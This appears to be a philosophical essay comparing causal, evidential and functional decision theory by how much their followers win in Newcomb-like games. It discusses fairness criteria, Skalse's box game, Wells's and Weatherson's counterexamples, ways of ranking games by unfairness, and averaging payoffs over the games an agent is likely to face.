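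Skalse's box game is an exception. Followers of X and Y find the same two boxes and know the same rule for filling them. Suppose X permits taking only one of the boxes, Y permits taking only the other, and each player knows her own theory but hasn't yet worked out which box it recommends. For a follower of X, taking the opaque box would be a sign that X permits it and that it is empty. For a follower of Y, it would be a sign that X forbids it and that it holds $2,000. Their situations are physically and experientially equivalent, but not epistemically.

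A defender of X could insist that we compare payoffs only between people with the same credences. The box game would then not be a case where Y outperforms X. But Skalse points out that the same requirement rules out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a follower of EDT who foresees that she will take one box is 99% confident that the million is there, while a follower of CDT who foresees that she will take both is only 1% confident. By this standard they are playing different games, so the $979,000 difference in their average winnings doesn't count in favor of EDT.

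The comparison would still count for players who can't predict their own choices. This restriction is awkward for supporters of the payoff criterion, who want to compare agents with accurate beliefs. If two people trust the predictor and will choose differently, they can have the same credences about what is in box B only if at least one of them is mistaken or unsure about what she will choose.

Skalse also considers a defence of X on which both players face the same game. Someone who lacks information can choose rationally and still get less than she might have, just as buying a lottery ticket is irrational even if the ticket wins. The comparison doesn't quite fit the box game, because a player's information logically entails what is in the opaque box. A defender could still say that X is right to recommend the transparent box to its followers. But it would be odd to add that Y is wrong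 to recommend the opaque box, which gets its followers $2,000. If both recommendations are right, the rational choice in a single game depends on which theory the player already follows. Skalse doesn't see how to make sense of that, and suspects it amounts to saying that the two players face different games.

### Did the one-boxers have better options?

Two-boxers have their own reason to reject the comparison in Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper gave it first, and Lewis and Joyce (in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, 1999) endorsed it. A one-boxer usually faces a full box, so she can have either $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, while a two-boxer usually faces an empty box and can have either nothing or $1,000. On this view, the one-boxer ends up richer because she had better options, even though she chose the worse of the two.

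*Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (Wells 2019) illustrates the reply with a game called Bluecomb. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people she judges to have blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. A blue-eyed player who always takes one box gets rich, and a green-eyed player who always takes both stays poor. Eye colour explains the difference, so nobody would conclude that taking one box is rational here. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans each player's brain for some property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. He thinks this property explains the one-boxers' wealth just as eye colour does in Bluecomb.

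The two games do differ under Greene's test, in which an experimenter gives people decision theories and compares their wealth. Teaching people to follow EDT before the predictor scans them would make many of them millionaires, but teaching green-eyed people to take one box wouldn't change their eyes or put any money in their boxes. The reply is therefore stronger if we should judge acts than if we should judge theories.

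A two-boxer can also keep a link between rationality and money by changing what she measures. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow imagines a debate in which a two-boxer comes to hold that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have. The million was there before the one-boxer chose, and if it therefore doesn't count as wealth she created, she comes out $1,000 behind the two-boxer.

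Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, argues that people who rely on unequal options may have to give up a familiar claim about free will. In an example inspired by Harry Frankfurt, a chip in Jones's brain can detect a pattern that must occur before he can decide to vote for McCain. If the chip detected it, a neurosurgeon called Black would make Jones vote for Obama. The pattern never occurs, and Jones votes for Obama for his own reasons. Philosophers who use such examples typically say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

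Ahmed replaces the votes with money. Pressing button O pays Jones $1,000, and pressing button M pays nothing. But a certain pattern must occur in Jones's brain before he can decide to press M, and if the chip detects it, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. He is like a two-boxer, and pressing M corresponds to one-boxing. By the reasoning of the voting example, he had no opportunity to press M without getting the million. But he did have an opportunity to press M, because Black never interferes with his choice of button, so he had an opportunity to get the million.

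A follower of CDT can answer that the chip detected nothing, so pressing M would have paid nothing. To be consistent, she should then also say that Jones could have voted for McCain. Ahmed's argument therefore gives a reason to abandon the reply only to people who accept the usual verdict on Frankfurt's examples.

A defender of CDT can attribute the one-boxers' wealth in Newcomb's problem to their better options, but can't explain why people beat CDT in DP(CDT) the same way, because every player in Skalse's box game has the same options. The table compares a follower of EDT with a follower of CDT in Newcomb's problem, and a follower of X with a follower of Y in the box game.

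| What might be the same for both players | Newcomb's problem | Skalse's box game |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states, acts and payoffs | Same | Same |
| Observations before choosing | Same | Same |
| Actual contents of the opaque box | Usually different | Same |
| Credences, if they know their own theories | Different | Different |
| Credences, if they don't | Can be the same | Can be the same |

None of these requirements discards the comparison in the box game while keeping the one in Newcomb's problem. Requiring the same contents discards only the comparison in Newcomb's problem, and requiring the same credences affects both games alike.

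### A bet with equal odds for everyone

If unequal options spoil the comparison in Newcomb's problem, a fairer contest between EDT and CDT would give followers of both theories the same options. Lewis looked for a game in which the taunt would apply to one-boxers, with a predictor who richly rewards people for whatever EDT counts as irrational. He concluded that the story contradicts itself. Once a player believes the predictor has rewarded a certain choice, making that choice is evidence of a reward, so EDT recommends it.

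Followers of EDT might still lose money in some other way. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions, and that EDT violates this principle while standard CDT doesn't. This difference seems to affect wealth in his baseball game, where a perfect predictor tells the player whether she will win her next bet. Everyone gets the same odds, yet followers of EDT lose money betting on the Red Sox, while followers of CDT supposedly gain the same amount betting on the Yankees.

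Ahmed and Huw Price objected that this result mixes two points of view. The table shows what each bet pays and how often people who always make that bet hear each announcement.

| Announcement | Always bets on the Yankees | Always bets on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| "You will win" | $1, in 90% of games | $2, in 10% of games |
| "You will lose" | −$2, in 10% of games | −$1, in 90% of games |
| Average | $0.70 | −$0.70 |

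Among people who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox always do better. Before the announcement, a player expects to do better by betting on the Yankees, and EDT recommends that bet. So EDT never recommends a bet that its followers expect, at the time, to do worse than the other.

The objection works as a defence of EDT, and it resembles the two-boxers' argument. Followers of EDT want to compare only people who have heard the same news, just as two-boxers want to compare only people who have the same money in front of them. A follower of CDT could reply that the contents of a box affect what her choice pays, whereas an announcement doesn't affect what a bet pays.

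The figure for CDT is also doubtful. As Arntzenius acknowledged in a footnote, it assumes that the player has no beliefs about which bet she will make. Suppose she hears that she will lose, and let *p* be her credence that the Yankees will win. Betting on the Yankees is better by the lights of CDT only if

$$p-2(1-p) > 2(1-p)-p$$

which means that *p* must exceed 2/3. But if she expects to bet on the Yankees, the news that she will lose tells her that the Yankees will probably lose, so *p* must be low. She can't both prefer that bet and expect to make it. Like the man in Death in Damascus, she has reason to change her mind whichever way she leans.

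Wells adds an option to pay a small fee at the start to silence the predictor. A follower of EDT pays because she foresees she would otherwise bet on the Red Sox. A follower of CDT who knows her own theory also pays, because she can't rely on herself to bet on the Yankees. Both then bet on the Yankees and end up equally rich.

### Wells's coin toss

Wells wanted a game in which chance gives everyone the same options and CDT's advice doesn't depend on what its followers expect themselves to do. He starts with a fair coin. If it lands heads, a box contains a cheque for $6,000, and if it lands tails, the box contains an invoice for $4,000. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and people who pay lose $2,000. Everyone agrees that the people who pay are poorer because they choose badly.

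In the full game, Newcomb Coin Toss, a predictor arrives after the coin has landed and predicts whether the player will buy the box. She turns a light on if the box contains the cheque and she predicts the player will take the box for free. She turns the light off if the box contains the invoice and she predicts the player will buy it. In the other two cases, she tosses another coin to decide whether the light is on. The player can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

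The table gives the average results for buying the box and taking it for free, before any fee, if the predictor is always right.

| What the player has seen | Chance of the cheque if she buys | Chance if she takes it free | Average if she buys | Average if she takes it free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 1 | 2/3 | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | 1/3 | 0 | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

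After seeing the light, a follower of EDT buys the box whether the light is on or off. Before seeing it, she can foresee this and wishes she wouldn't. If she looks, she expects to lose $2,000. If she pays the fee, she will take the box for free and expects to lose only $1,000, so she pays it.

A follower of CDT sees that buying the box can't change what is in it and would leave her $3,000 poorer whatever it contains. She looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. She would make this choice whatever she believed about her own future acts, so the instability in the baseball game doesn't arise. Wells concludes that the best explanation of her greater wealth is that CDT gives better advice, and he rejects EDT.

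The fee is essential to his argument. Without it, followers of EDT could defend themselves as they did in the baseball game. They could point out that buyers do better than non-buyers who saw the light in the same state, and that buyers average less only because they find the light off three times in four. With the fee, a follower of EDT expects to lose money even as she decides to pay.

One objection is that the follower of EDT does badly only because she can't bind herself. If she could commit to looking at the light and then taking the box for free, EDT would tell her to, and she would do as well as a follower of CDT. Wells accepts this for a version of the game in which players hand their instructions to a proxy. But in the version without a proxy, followers of CDT can't bind themselves either, so that can't explain why only followers of EDT lose.

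### Ahmed's reply

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies that Wells hasn't described a game in which followers of EDT have the same opportunities as followers of CDT but end up poorer. He argues that Wells's example could be any of four games, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in all of them, though they typically have better opportunities too. He adds a game in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up poorer.

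The central complaint, as *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) summarises it, is that the comparison between followers of EDT and CDT isn't like for like. When deciding whether to pay the fee, each player knows which theory she will later follow, so the two have different evidence about what will happen if they look at the light.

Ahmed's complaint comes close to requiring epistemic equivalence, and Weatherson replies that this has the drawback Skalse described. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of EDT believes that the opaque box is full and a follower of CDT believes that it is empty. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the complaint blocks Wells's argument against EDT, but it also prevents followers of EDT from using their wealth in Newcomb's problem as an argument against CDT.

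A defender of EDT could try to keep both positions by restricting the comparison to players who can't predict themselves. One-boxers would still come out ahead in Newcomb's problem, but the restriction wouldn't help EDT in Wells's game. Suppose both players think there is less than a 2/3 chance that they would buy the box after looking at the light. Looking then seems better than paying the fee, so both look. The follower of EDT buys the box and loses $2,000 on average, while the follower of CDT takes it for free and gains $1,000. The defender would have to compare only people who have seen the light in the same condition.

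### A game that doesn't depend on self-knowledge

Weatherson designed a game to avoid Ahmed's complaint. A fair coin lands where only the player can see it, and she announces "Up" or "Down". A demon then guesses how the coin landed. Before the game, he predicted with near-perfect accuracy what she would announce after heads and after tails. If he did not expect her announcement, or if it gives him no information about the coin, he guesses at random. The player's payoffs, in units of utility, are as follows:

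| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone announces "Up" after heads. The theories differ only after tails, when the player's expected payoff depends on what the demon predicted she would announce.

| Announcement after tails | Demon predicted "Up" | Demon predicted "Down" |
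|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

A follower of EDT expects the demon to have predicted correctly, so she compares 34 with 44 and announces "Down". Her announcements reveal how the coin landed, and she averages 42 over the whole game.

CDT alone doesn't determine the choice, because each option is better if the demon predicted it. Weatherson describes several versions of CDT that differ in such cases. Arntzenius's version gives the same recommendation as EDT here. Gallow's version recommends the option whose row has the larger total, which is "Up", with 74 against 66 for "Down". Gallow's followers therefore announce "Up" however the coin lands, so the demon has to guess at random and they average 127.

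Weatherson says all players are in the same subjective state after tails, since they all believe that they would have announced "Up" after heads and that the demon knew this. Their states aren't quite epistemically equivalent in Skalse's sense, because a self-aware follower of EDT thinks the demon predicted "Down" after tails, while a self-aware follower of Gallow's theory thinks he predicted "Up". But neither theory's recommendation depends on that belief, so this difference in belief can't explain why the players choose differently.

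Weatherson concludes that followers of EDT can't consistently use payoffs as an argument against CDT. He doesn't offer the game as evidence for Gallow's theory, whose followers still do worse than followers of EDT in Newcomb's problem. If we replace the prize of 400 with any positive amount below 60, followers of EDT do better on average than followers of Gallow's theory. But that prize is available only after heads, when both theories recommend "Up". It has no bearing on the choice after tails, which is the only choice the theories disagree about.

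## Ranking games by how unfair they are

Definitions of fairness separate fair games, where a loss counts fully against a theory, from unfair ones, where it doesn't count at all. We could instead rank games by how unfair they are, and count a loss less the more unfair the game is. A defender of FDT could then admit that its followers lose in Newcomb's Revenge, and a critic could give some weight to Newcomb's problem without calling it perfectly fair.

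Nobody seems to have published a ranking of games by how unfair they are, though *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* comes close. It describes decision problems as a "tower of assumptions". Predictors can deceive simulated players if we stop assuming that players know what simulations they might be in, and can pay people for following a particular theory if we stop assuming that predictors can't see a player's theory. The post doesn't rank the games that become possible without these assumptions, because it treats the gains and losses in them as cancelling out.

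A commenter on *How can we compare decision theories?* argues that some games are stranger than others. People ordinarily treat each other according to what they expect each other to do, which we call judging someone's character, and Newcomb's predictor does the same. Rewarding someone for her genes, or for how she reached her decision, would be much odder. A commenter on *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* instead sees a "sharp divide" between fair games and the rest, even when an unfair game's description sounds natural.

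### Four levels of dependence

One way to rank games is by what a player's payoff depends on. Let *a* be the act she performs, *s* what she would do in each situation that could arise in this game, *o* what she would do in other games, and *T* her decision theory. Chance and outside facts, such as whether she has a lesion, can affect the payoff at any level of the ranking.

| Level | Payoff | Examples |
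|---|---|---|
| Act | *f*(*a*) | Smoking lesion, Skalse's box game |
| Same game | *f*(*a*, *s*) | Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker |
| Other games | *f*(*a*, *s*, *o*) | Newcomb's Revenge, TrollBot |
| Theory | *f*(*a*, *s*, *o*, *T*) | A demon who kills followers of CDT |

A game belongs at the lowest level whose formula fits it. The same story can fit more than one level, so we have to know how the game works to place it. omnizoid imagines a demon who pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT. A commenter asked how the demon finds out who follows those theories. If it simulates people in a Newcomb-like problem, a follower of FDT who knows this should take both boxes in that problem, since a billion dollars is more than a million. The game then belongs with Newcomb's Revenge. If the demon looks directly into people's minds, the game belongs at the theory level. omnizoid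 answered that the demon is omniscient, which puts the game at the theory level but doesn't explain the mechanism.

The four levels capture the intuition that the demon is more unfair than Newcomb's predictor, but they don't help a theory that loses Skalse's box game. As Skalse notes, the payoff there depends only on the act. If *F* is the class of games at the act level, then for every theory that gives advice in its own box game,

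$$\forall T\ \exists G \in F\ \exists T':\ V(T',G) > V(T,G)$$

Every theory loses in at least one of the fairest games, where a loss counts most. The exception is still a theory that permits either box and whose followers happen to take the transparent one.

A theorem in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* might seem to contradict this. The theorem concerns an official who could make everyone follow one theory, perhaps through education, and wants to maximise average utility. It assumes that agents have correct beliefs about whatever their theory requires them to consider, and that a theory affects utility only through the act it leads to. Under these assumptions, CDT yields at least as much average utility as any theory that prescribes the same act to everyone.

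The paper also introduces "personal decision theory", whose followers consider how an act affects them, not its average effect on the population. If smoking benefits 60% of people and harms the rest, everyone who follows CDT, as the paper defines it, smokes, while followers of personal decision theory smoke only if it benefits them. Under the same assumptions, no theory does better than personal decision theory.

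The box game meets the assumption about effects, since a player's theory matters only through the box she takes. But it doesn't meet the assumption about beliefs. In the box game for personal decision theory, a follower who knew what both boxes would give her would run into the same contradiction as a perfectly self-aware follower of CDT in DP(CDT). The theorem therefore doesn't cover the game.

### Setting apart games that refer to a theory

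We can also treat any game whose rules refer to a particular decision theory as more unfair than one whose rules don't. We can test for this by swapping one theory for another in the rules and seeing whether they change. Newcomb's predictor examines whoever is playing, so her rule stays the same if we swap FDT and CDT. The box game's rule changes, because DP(FDT) becomes DP(CDT). The test should apply to what the organiser computes, since he could compute FDT's answer without using its name.

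This moves the box games from the bottom of the ranking to the top and gives each theory a game of its own at the same level. The table lists the dollar payoffs for three of these games, played by people who know what the other theories permit.

| Game | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP(CDT) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| DP(EDT) | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| DP(FDT) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

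The EDT entry assumes that a follower in DP(EDT) hasn't yet worked out what EDT permits. She treats taking the opaque box as a sign that EDT permits it and that the box is empty, so she takes the transparent one. The CDT entry for DP(CDT) needs a stronger assumption, because CDT gives a perfectly self-aware follower no consistent advice there. It assumes that she can't work out what CDT permits and thinks the opaque box is probably empty, so she takes the transparent one. If she thinks the opaque box is probably full, she takes it and gets nothing, while the others get $1,000 from the transparent box. In both cases she gets $1,000 less than the others.

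The losses therefore cancel when we compare these three theories. They wouldn't cancel if the prizes in DP(FDT) were a thousand times larger than those in the other two games, so we have to compare games with equal stakes. They also needn't cancel for every theory. Someone whose theory is always to take the transparent box gets only $1,000 in all three games, because she never uses what she knows about the other theories.

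Some games that refer to a particular theory have no matching game to cancel them. In Schwarz's procreation case, a man whose father followed FDT is miserable if he follows FDT and happy if he follows CDT. If the two theories are swapped, the father followed CDT and would probably have had no children, whatever theory his son would have followed. The swapped game therefore doesn't give followers of CDT a loss to match the one FDT's followers suffer in the original. A defender of FDT can answer that the original game is among the most unfair and should count least. Heighn's version, in which the father follows whatever theory his son follows, ranks as fairer because it doesn't refer to a particular theory. It also favours FDT, since followers of FDT would rather be miserable than never have existed.

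### A comparison of CDT, EDT and FDT

The swap test isn't enough by itself. Newcomb's Revenge refers to no theory, so the test would place it beside Newcomb's problem, and FDT's loss in the first would count as much as its gain in the second. We can combine the two methods by using the four levels to rank games that refer to no theory and placing all other games, including the box games, above them.

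The next table shows how many dollars each theory's followers fall behind the best of the three. It uses the same probabilities as before and again assumes that followers of EDT don't smoke. The demon in Newcomb's Revenge makes no mistakes.

| Game | Level | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | Act | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Newcomb's problem | Same game | 979,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparent Newcomb | Same game | 979,010 | 979,010 | 0 |
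| XOR blackmail | Same game | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | Other games | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The three box games together | Refers to a theory | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

FDT never does worse than CDT or EDT at the two lowest levels of unfairness. It loses to CDT only in the Revenge and in FDT's own box game, and both rank as more unfair than Newcomb's problem, where FDT beats CDT. EDT does better than FDT only in DP(FDT), and DP(EDT) cancels that advantage. CDT and EDT are harder to order, because CDT does better in the smoking lesion problem and XOR blackmail, while EDT does better in Newcomb's problem.

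Weatherson remarks that doing better in one problem means little unless the rival theory does better in none. If we rank games by unfairness, a win can still mean something when the rival wins only in more unfair games. But this doesn't help EDT against Gallow's version of CDT. EDT wins in Newcomb's problem, and Gallow's theory wins in Weatherson's coin game, which is at the same level of unfairness. Followers of Gallow's theory average 127 in the coin game, while followers of EDT average 42. A follower of FDT who compares whole policies announces "Up" however the coin lands and also averages 127, so the coin game doesn't weaken FDT's position.

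These results cover only the games we have listed. Supporters of FDT haven't proved that it never loses at the two lowest levels, and a single new game could change the comparison.

### Games that are hard to compare

Ranking games on four levels works only if everything a payoff can depend on falls into a single order. Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem that forum users credit to Gary Drescher, doesn't fit such an order. It resembles Newcomb's problem, but the predictor can foresee only the choices of agents whose algorithms are below a certain complexity, and may be wrong about the rest. Two players who would both take one box could get different amounts because one has a more complicated algorithm. The payoff doesn't depend on what they would do in another game or on which decision theory they follow, so it is unclear whether this problem is more or less unfair than Newcomb's Revenge.

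Respondents in the forum thread *is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* gave several incompatible answers. One had defined three roughly equivalent classes of fair games for updateless decision theory, using single-player game trees, programs with oracle access, and formulas in provability logic. The problem fits none of them, and he agreed that it didn't seem fair in spirit.

Another respondent thought it looked fair if we imagine a long series of such games, where the player and the predictor know what happened in all the earlier games. The predictor is a "logical inductor", an algorithm that learns to assign probabilities to claims it can't yet prove. If an agent acts on a stable policy, this predictor eventually learns the policy, whatever the agent's source code. Payoffs then depend only on the policy, so a game that looks unfair when played once can look fair in a series.

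A third respondent counted a game as fair if it captures some aspect of a real problem, and asked why anyone would want a definition that excludes a game that a good theory could solve. The original questioner replied that real problems can be unfair too. He thought it useful to study classes of games separately because one class had led to CDT and another to TDT.

A defender of the ranking can accept that some games can't be ranked against each other. On this view, one game is more unfair than another only if its payoffs depend on everything the other's depend on, plus something else. Newcomb's Revenge is then more unfair than a simple choice between $1 and $100, but can't be ranked against Agent Simulates Predictor. This partial ranking still supports a verdict if every game a theory loses is more unfair than some game it wins. It gives no verdict if a loss and a win are in games that can't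 be compared. So a defender of FDT who relies on Newcomb's problem has to show that each game FDT loses is more unfair than Newcomb's problem, not just that it is strange.

### Where to put Newcomb's problem

Defenders of CDT will object that Newcomb's problem ranks too low. They think a one-boxer gets more than a two-boxer mainly because her theory led the predictor to fill her box before she acted.

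The model in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* lets us measure this effect. Let *x* be the small prize and *z* the large one. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to predict two-boxing if we give someone CDT instead of EDT. If we hold the player's act fixed, following EDT instead of CDT gains her *z*Δ on average, because it makes the large prize more likely. Her act then costs her *x*, because EDT tells her to leave the small prize behind. Her overall advantage is therefore

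$$V(\text{EDT},G)-V(\text{CDT},G)=z\Delta-x$$

If a predictor is right 99% of the time about followers of either theory, Δ is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The direct effect of following EDT is then worth $980,000, and subtracting the $1,000 leaves a gap of $979,000.

A defender of CDT could treat *z*Δ as a measure of unfairness, though the paper doesn't. Suppose the predictor relies on age, sex and education, which influence the theories people hold. She could be very accurate in the ordinary population, yet teaching someone EDT might hardly change the prediction. If Δ were 0.0005, the direct effect would be worth only $500, and a follower of EDT who took one box would end up $500 poorer than a follower of CDT. With these prizes, CDT does better than EDT in such games whenever Δ is below 0.001 and worse whenever it is above. A defender of CDT can therefore say that CDT loses only in the less fair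 versions of Newcomb's problem.

Defenders of FDT would rank the games differently, since their way of supposing an act makes Newcomb's problem fair. But the philosopher William MacAskill, whom omnizoid quotes, raised a difficulty for them about borderline cases. In one case, a physical process, like the lesion, tends to make people take one box and also puts money in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes, because the process doesn't depend on the player's reasoning. In the second case, another agent looks at the process and fills the box if it shows that the player will take only one. MacAskill expects supporters of FDT to recommend one-boxing in the second case, though he sees no reason why it should matter that the process works through an agent.

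MacAskill also imagines making the process gradually more complicated until it resembles a predictor. FDT's advice must change suddenly at some point, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference. If FDT's supporters rank these cases by whether the prediction depends on the player's procedure, their ranking must also change suddenly at that point. Heighn replied that the agent who looks at the process is using a mere correlation, so FDT recommends two-boxing in both of MacAskill's first two cases. omnizoid thought that the agent was in effect predicting the output of the player's reasoning. Their disagreement shows that even people who understand FDT can find its ranking hard to apply.

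A defender of the ranking can look for verdicts that hold wherever we rank Newcomb's problem. One such verdict is that FDT does better than EDT in our table. Both theories get the same payoff in Newcomb's problem, so moving it doesn't affect the comparison. FDT also does better in the smoking lesion problem, which both sides consider fair if followers of EDT really abstain. If we move the other games with predictors up to the level of the Revenge, FDT still does at least as well as EDT in each of them.

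This verdict depends on comparing people from the start of each game. A follower of EDT could insist on comparing only people who have already received the letter in XOR blackmail, and FDT would then lose part of its advantage.

FDT's advantage over CDT depends much more on the ranking. If Newcomb's problem and the Revenge are equally unfair, each theory has a large win at the same level of unfairness. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that claims that FDT gets more utility are vague, and implausible when made precise. Ranking games by unfairness can make the claim precise, but the claim then depends on a ranking that defenders of CDT have no reason to accept.

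### Many small losses against one large loss

Even if everyone agreed on the order, we would still need to know how much more a loss counts in a fairer game. Suppose any loss in a fairer game outweighs all losses in less fair games. CDT then ranks above EDT because its followers gain $1,000 in the smoking lesion problem, even though they lose $979,000 in Newcomb's problem. It would still rank higher if the gain were one cent.

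Alternatively, we could multiply the losses at each level by a weight. If we count each game in the table once and use only the two lowest levels, CDT ranks above EDT only if a dollar lost at the act level counts more than 978 times as much as a dollar lost at the same-game level. The order of the levels alone gives us no reason to choose a ratio of 10 over one of 10,000.

The defender's best reply is to look for comparisons that come out the same for all reasonable weights. Number the levels from fairest to most unfair. Let *d*ₖ be how much more followers of one theory get than followers of another, in total, at level *k*. Give each level a weight *w*ₖ that is never negative and never increases as games become more unfair. With four levels, we can write the weighted total as

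$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k d_k=(w_1-w_2)d_1+(w_2-w_3)(d_1+d_2)+(w_3-w_4)(d_1+d_2+d_3)+w_4(d_1+d_2+d_3+d_4)$$

None of the multipliers on the right can be negative. So if the running totals *d*₁, *d*₁ + *d*₂ and so on are never negative, the first theory does at least as well whatever the weights. If any running total is negative, the second theory does better for some choice of weights.

| Comparison | Act level | Adding same-game level | Adding Newcomb's Revenge | Adding box games |
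|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT minus EDT | 1,000 | 980,910 | 980,910 | 980,910 |
| FDT minus CDT | 0 | 1,958,010 | 958,010 | 958,010 |
| CDT minus EDT | 1,000 | −977,100 | 22,900 | 22,900 |

FDT passes this test against both rivals. CDT and EDT remain unranked, because their order depends on the weights. But FDT's result against CDT depends on which games are included. "Bloody Revenge", from *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, has prizes of $1 million and $1 billion. As in Newcomb's Revenge, everyone can take the smaller prize. If the simulated player doesn't know that Bloody Revenge is the game that pays, followers of FDT miss the larger prize and get $1 billion less than followers of CDT. Adding this game would make the running total negative.

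Ranking games by unfairness doesn't determine which games to include or how many times to count each one. A defender of FDT therefore can't use the ranking alone to justify including the game's mirror image, which would cancel the loss.

FDT still has an advantage over EDT after these changes, as long as we compare people from the start of each game and followers of EDT abstain from smoking. We can judge worse theories more clearly. Followers of Alphabetic Decision Theory, for example, take an apple worth $1 over a bond worth $100. They never do better than followers of CDT, who choose the act with the highest expected payoff, in games where payoffs depend only on the act, the rules refer to no theory, and the player knows each act's expected payoff.

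Neither result makes any theory universally optimal. Followers of FDT still get $1,000 in DP(FDT) while followers of CDT get $2,000, however fair or unfair we call the game. Cancelling FDT's loss against EDT's loss in DP(EDT) helps us compare the two theories, but both losses remain.

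## Averaging payoffs over the games an agent is likely to meet

Followers of FDT lose $1,000 in DP(FDT), but nobody is likely to offer them that game. A commenter on *How can we compare decision theories?* was sure that people can invent a game to defeat any theory, but such games didn't interest him. He wanted to know which theory does best in the futures that actually lie ahead. Bentarm's post had similarly ended by saying that a good decision theory presumably handles the problems we are likely to face, but he didn't know of a good formal account of which problems those are.

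We could count only the games that someone could set up in practice, or we could weight every game by its probability. Only weighting by probability does much to address Skalse's box game.

### Games that someone could build

The box game is easy to set up. The organiser needs two boxes, up to $3,000 and a way to work out what theory X permits. Skalse noted that anyone able to use X must already have a way to do this. For Alphabetic Decision Theory, it takes a few seconds. "Opaque" comes before "transparent", so the theory picks the opaque box and the organiser leaves it empty. The alphabetical agent gets nothing, while anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.

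Newcomb's problem is harder to set up than the box game because it requires someone who can predict the player's choice. If we excluded games for being impractical, we would therefore exclude Newcomb's problem before the box game, but supporters of FDT want to keep Newcomb's problem and exclude the box game.

Newcomb's problem would probably survive too, since one-boxers do better on average even when the predictor is right only 51% of the time. A rich and slightly perceptive friend could run the game. But she and Skalse's organiser have little reason to run their games, because they would be giving money away, so these games may be very unlikely even though they are easy to build.

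### Weighting games by probability

Let *P*(*G*) be the probability that the game an agent faces is *G*. We can then score a theory *T* by its average payoff:

$$W(T)=\sum_G P(G)\,V(T,G)$$

Suppose there are only two games. In game 1, theory A's choice earns $100,000 and theory B's choice earns nothing. In game 2, a predictor has filled the envelopes according to what the player would do in game 1, so that B's followers get $1,000,000 and A's followers get $1,000. If game 1 has probability *p*, A has the higher average when

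$$100{,}000\,p+1{,}000\,(1-p) > 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p)$$

which means that *p* must exceed 999,000/1,099,000, or about 0.909. Game 1 has to be about ten times as common as game 2.

| Probability of game 1 | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $50,500 | $500,000 |
| 0.90 | $90,100 | $100,000 |
| 0.95 | $95,050 | $50,000 |
| 0.99 | $99,010 | $10,000 |

The ranking also depends on which other games we include. If we add game 2's mirror image and give it the same probability as game 2, the two cancel, and A has the higher average as long as game 1 has any chance of being played.

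Using probabilities makes the box game nearly harmless. If DP(X) is one game in a million, followers of X lose an average of a tenth of a cent per game by giving the wrong answer in it. But the loss doesn't disappear. Let Y again be X with this one answer reversed. If X permits only one box, and no other game rewards people for what they would do in DP(X), then

$$W(Y)-W(X)=1{,}000\,P(DP(X))$$

So X can have the best average only if DP(X) has probability zero. If someone gives every box game a nonzero probability, no theory is best among those that always permit exactly one option. Each can be improved slightly, just as there is no largest number below 1. But if payoffs have an upper limit, some theories come within a cent of the highest average that any theory could approach, which is close enough for most practical purposes.

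### "Just use priors"

Neither followers of A nor followers of B adjust their choice in game 1 to the probability of game 2. As commenters on Bentarm's post replied, a sensible player would take the probabilities into account. If she chooses a policy for both games before she knows which she will face, she can copy A when *p* is above 0.909 and B when it is below. If her probabilities are accurate, she gets the higher of the two averages in every row of the table.

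One commenter considered this dependence on probabilities a serious flaw in updateless decision theory, which chooses policies this way. The reply "just use priors" didn't completely satisfy him. He wanted a theory that needs only a description of the game at hand. He expected such a theory to win in game 1 and lose in game 2. A player who relies on priors can't tell whether to take the $100,000 in front of her until she has decided how likely she was to meet a predictor who pays people for leaving it.

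Her prior can also be wrong. Suppose she gives game 1 a probability of 0.95, but half of all games are game 2. She copies A and averages $50,500, when she could have averaged $500,000. Another commenter proposed an "Occamian" prior, which gives simpler possibilities more weight, and said that some strategies would then be best on average. The reply was that a strategy chosen this way can do abysmally if the actual probabilities are different.

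We could instead judge her by her own probabilities. No one can then score higher than she does, because she chose the policy with the highest average payoff according to those probabilities. But the same is true of anyone who maximises the average payoff by her own probabilities, however strange her prior, so this test can't rank theories. To rank them by weighted averages, the person making the comparison needs a reason to prefer some weights to others.

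### Giving every game the same weight

In the theory of search algorithms, weighting all problems equally, which might seem the most neutral choice, gives every algorithm the same average performance. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that if an algorithm does better than another on one class of problems, it does correspondingly worse on the rest.

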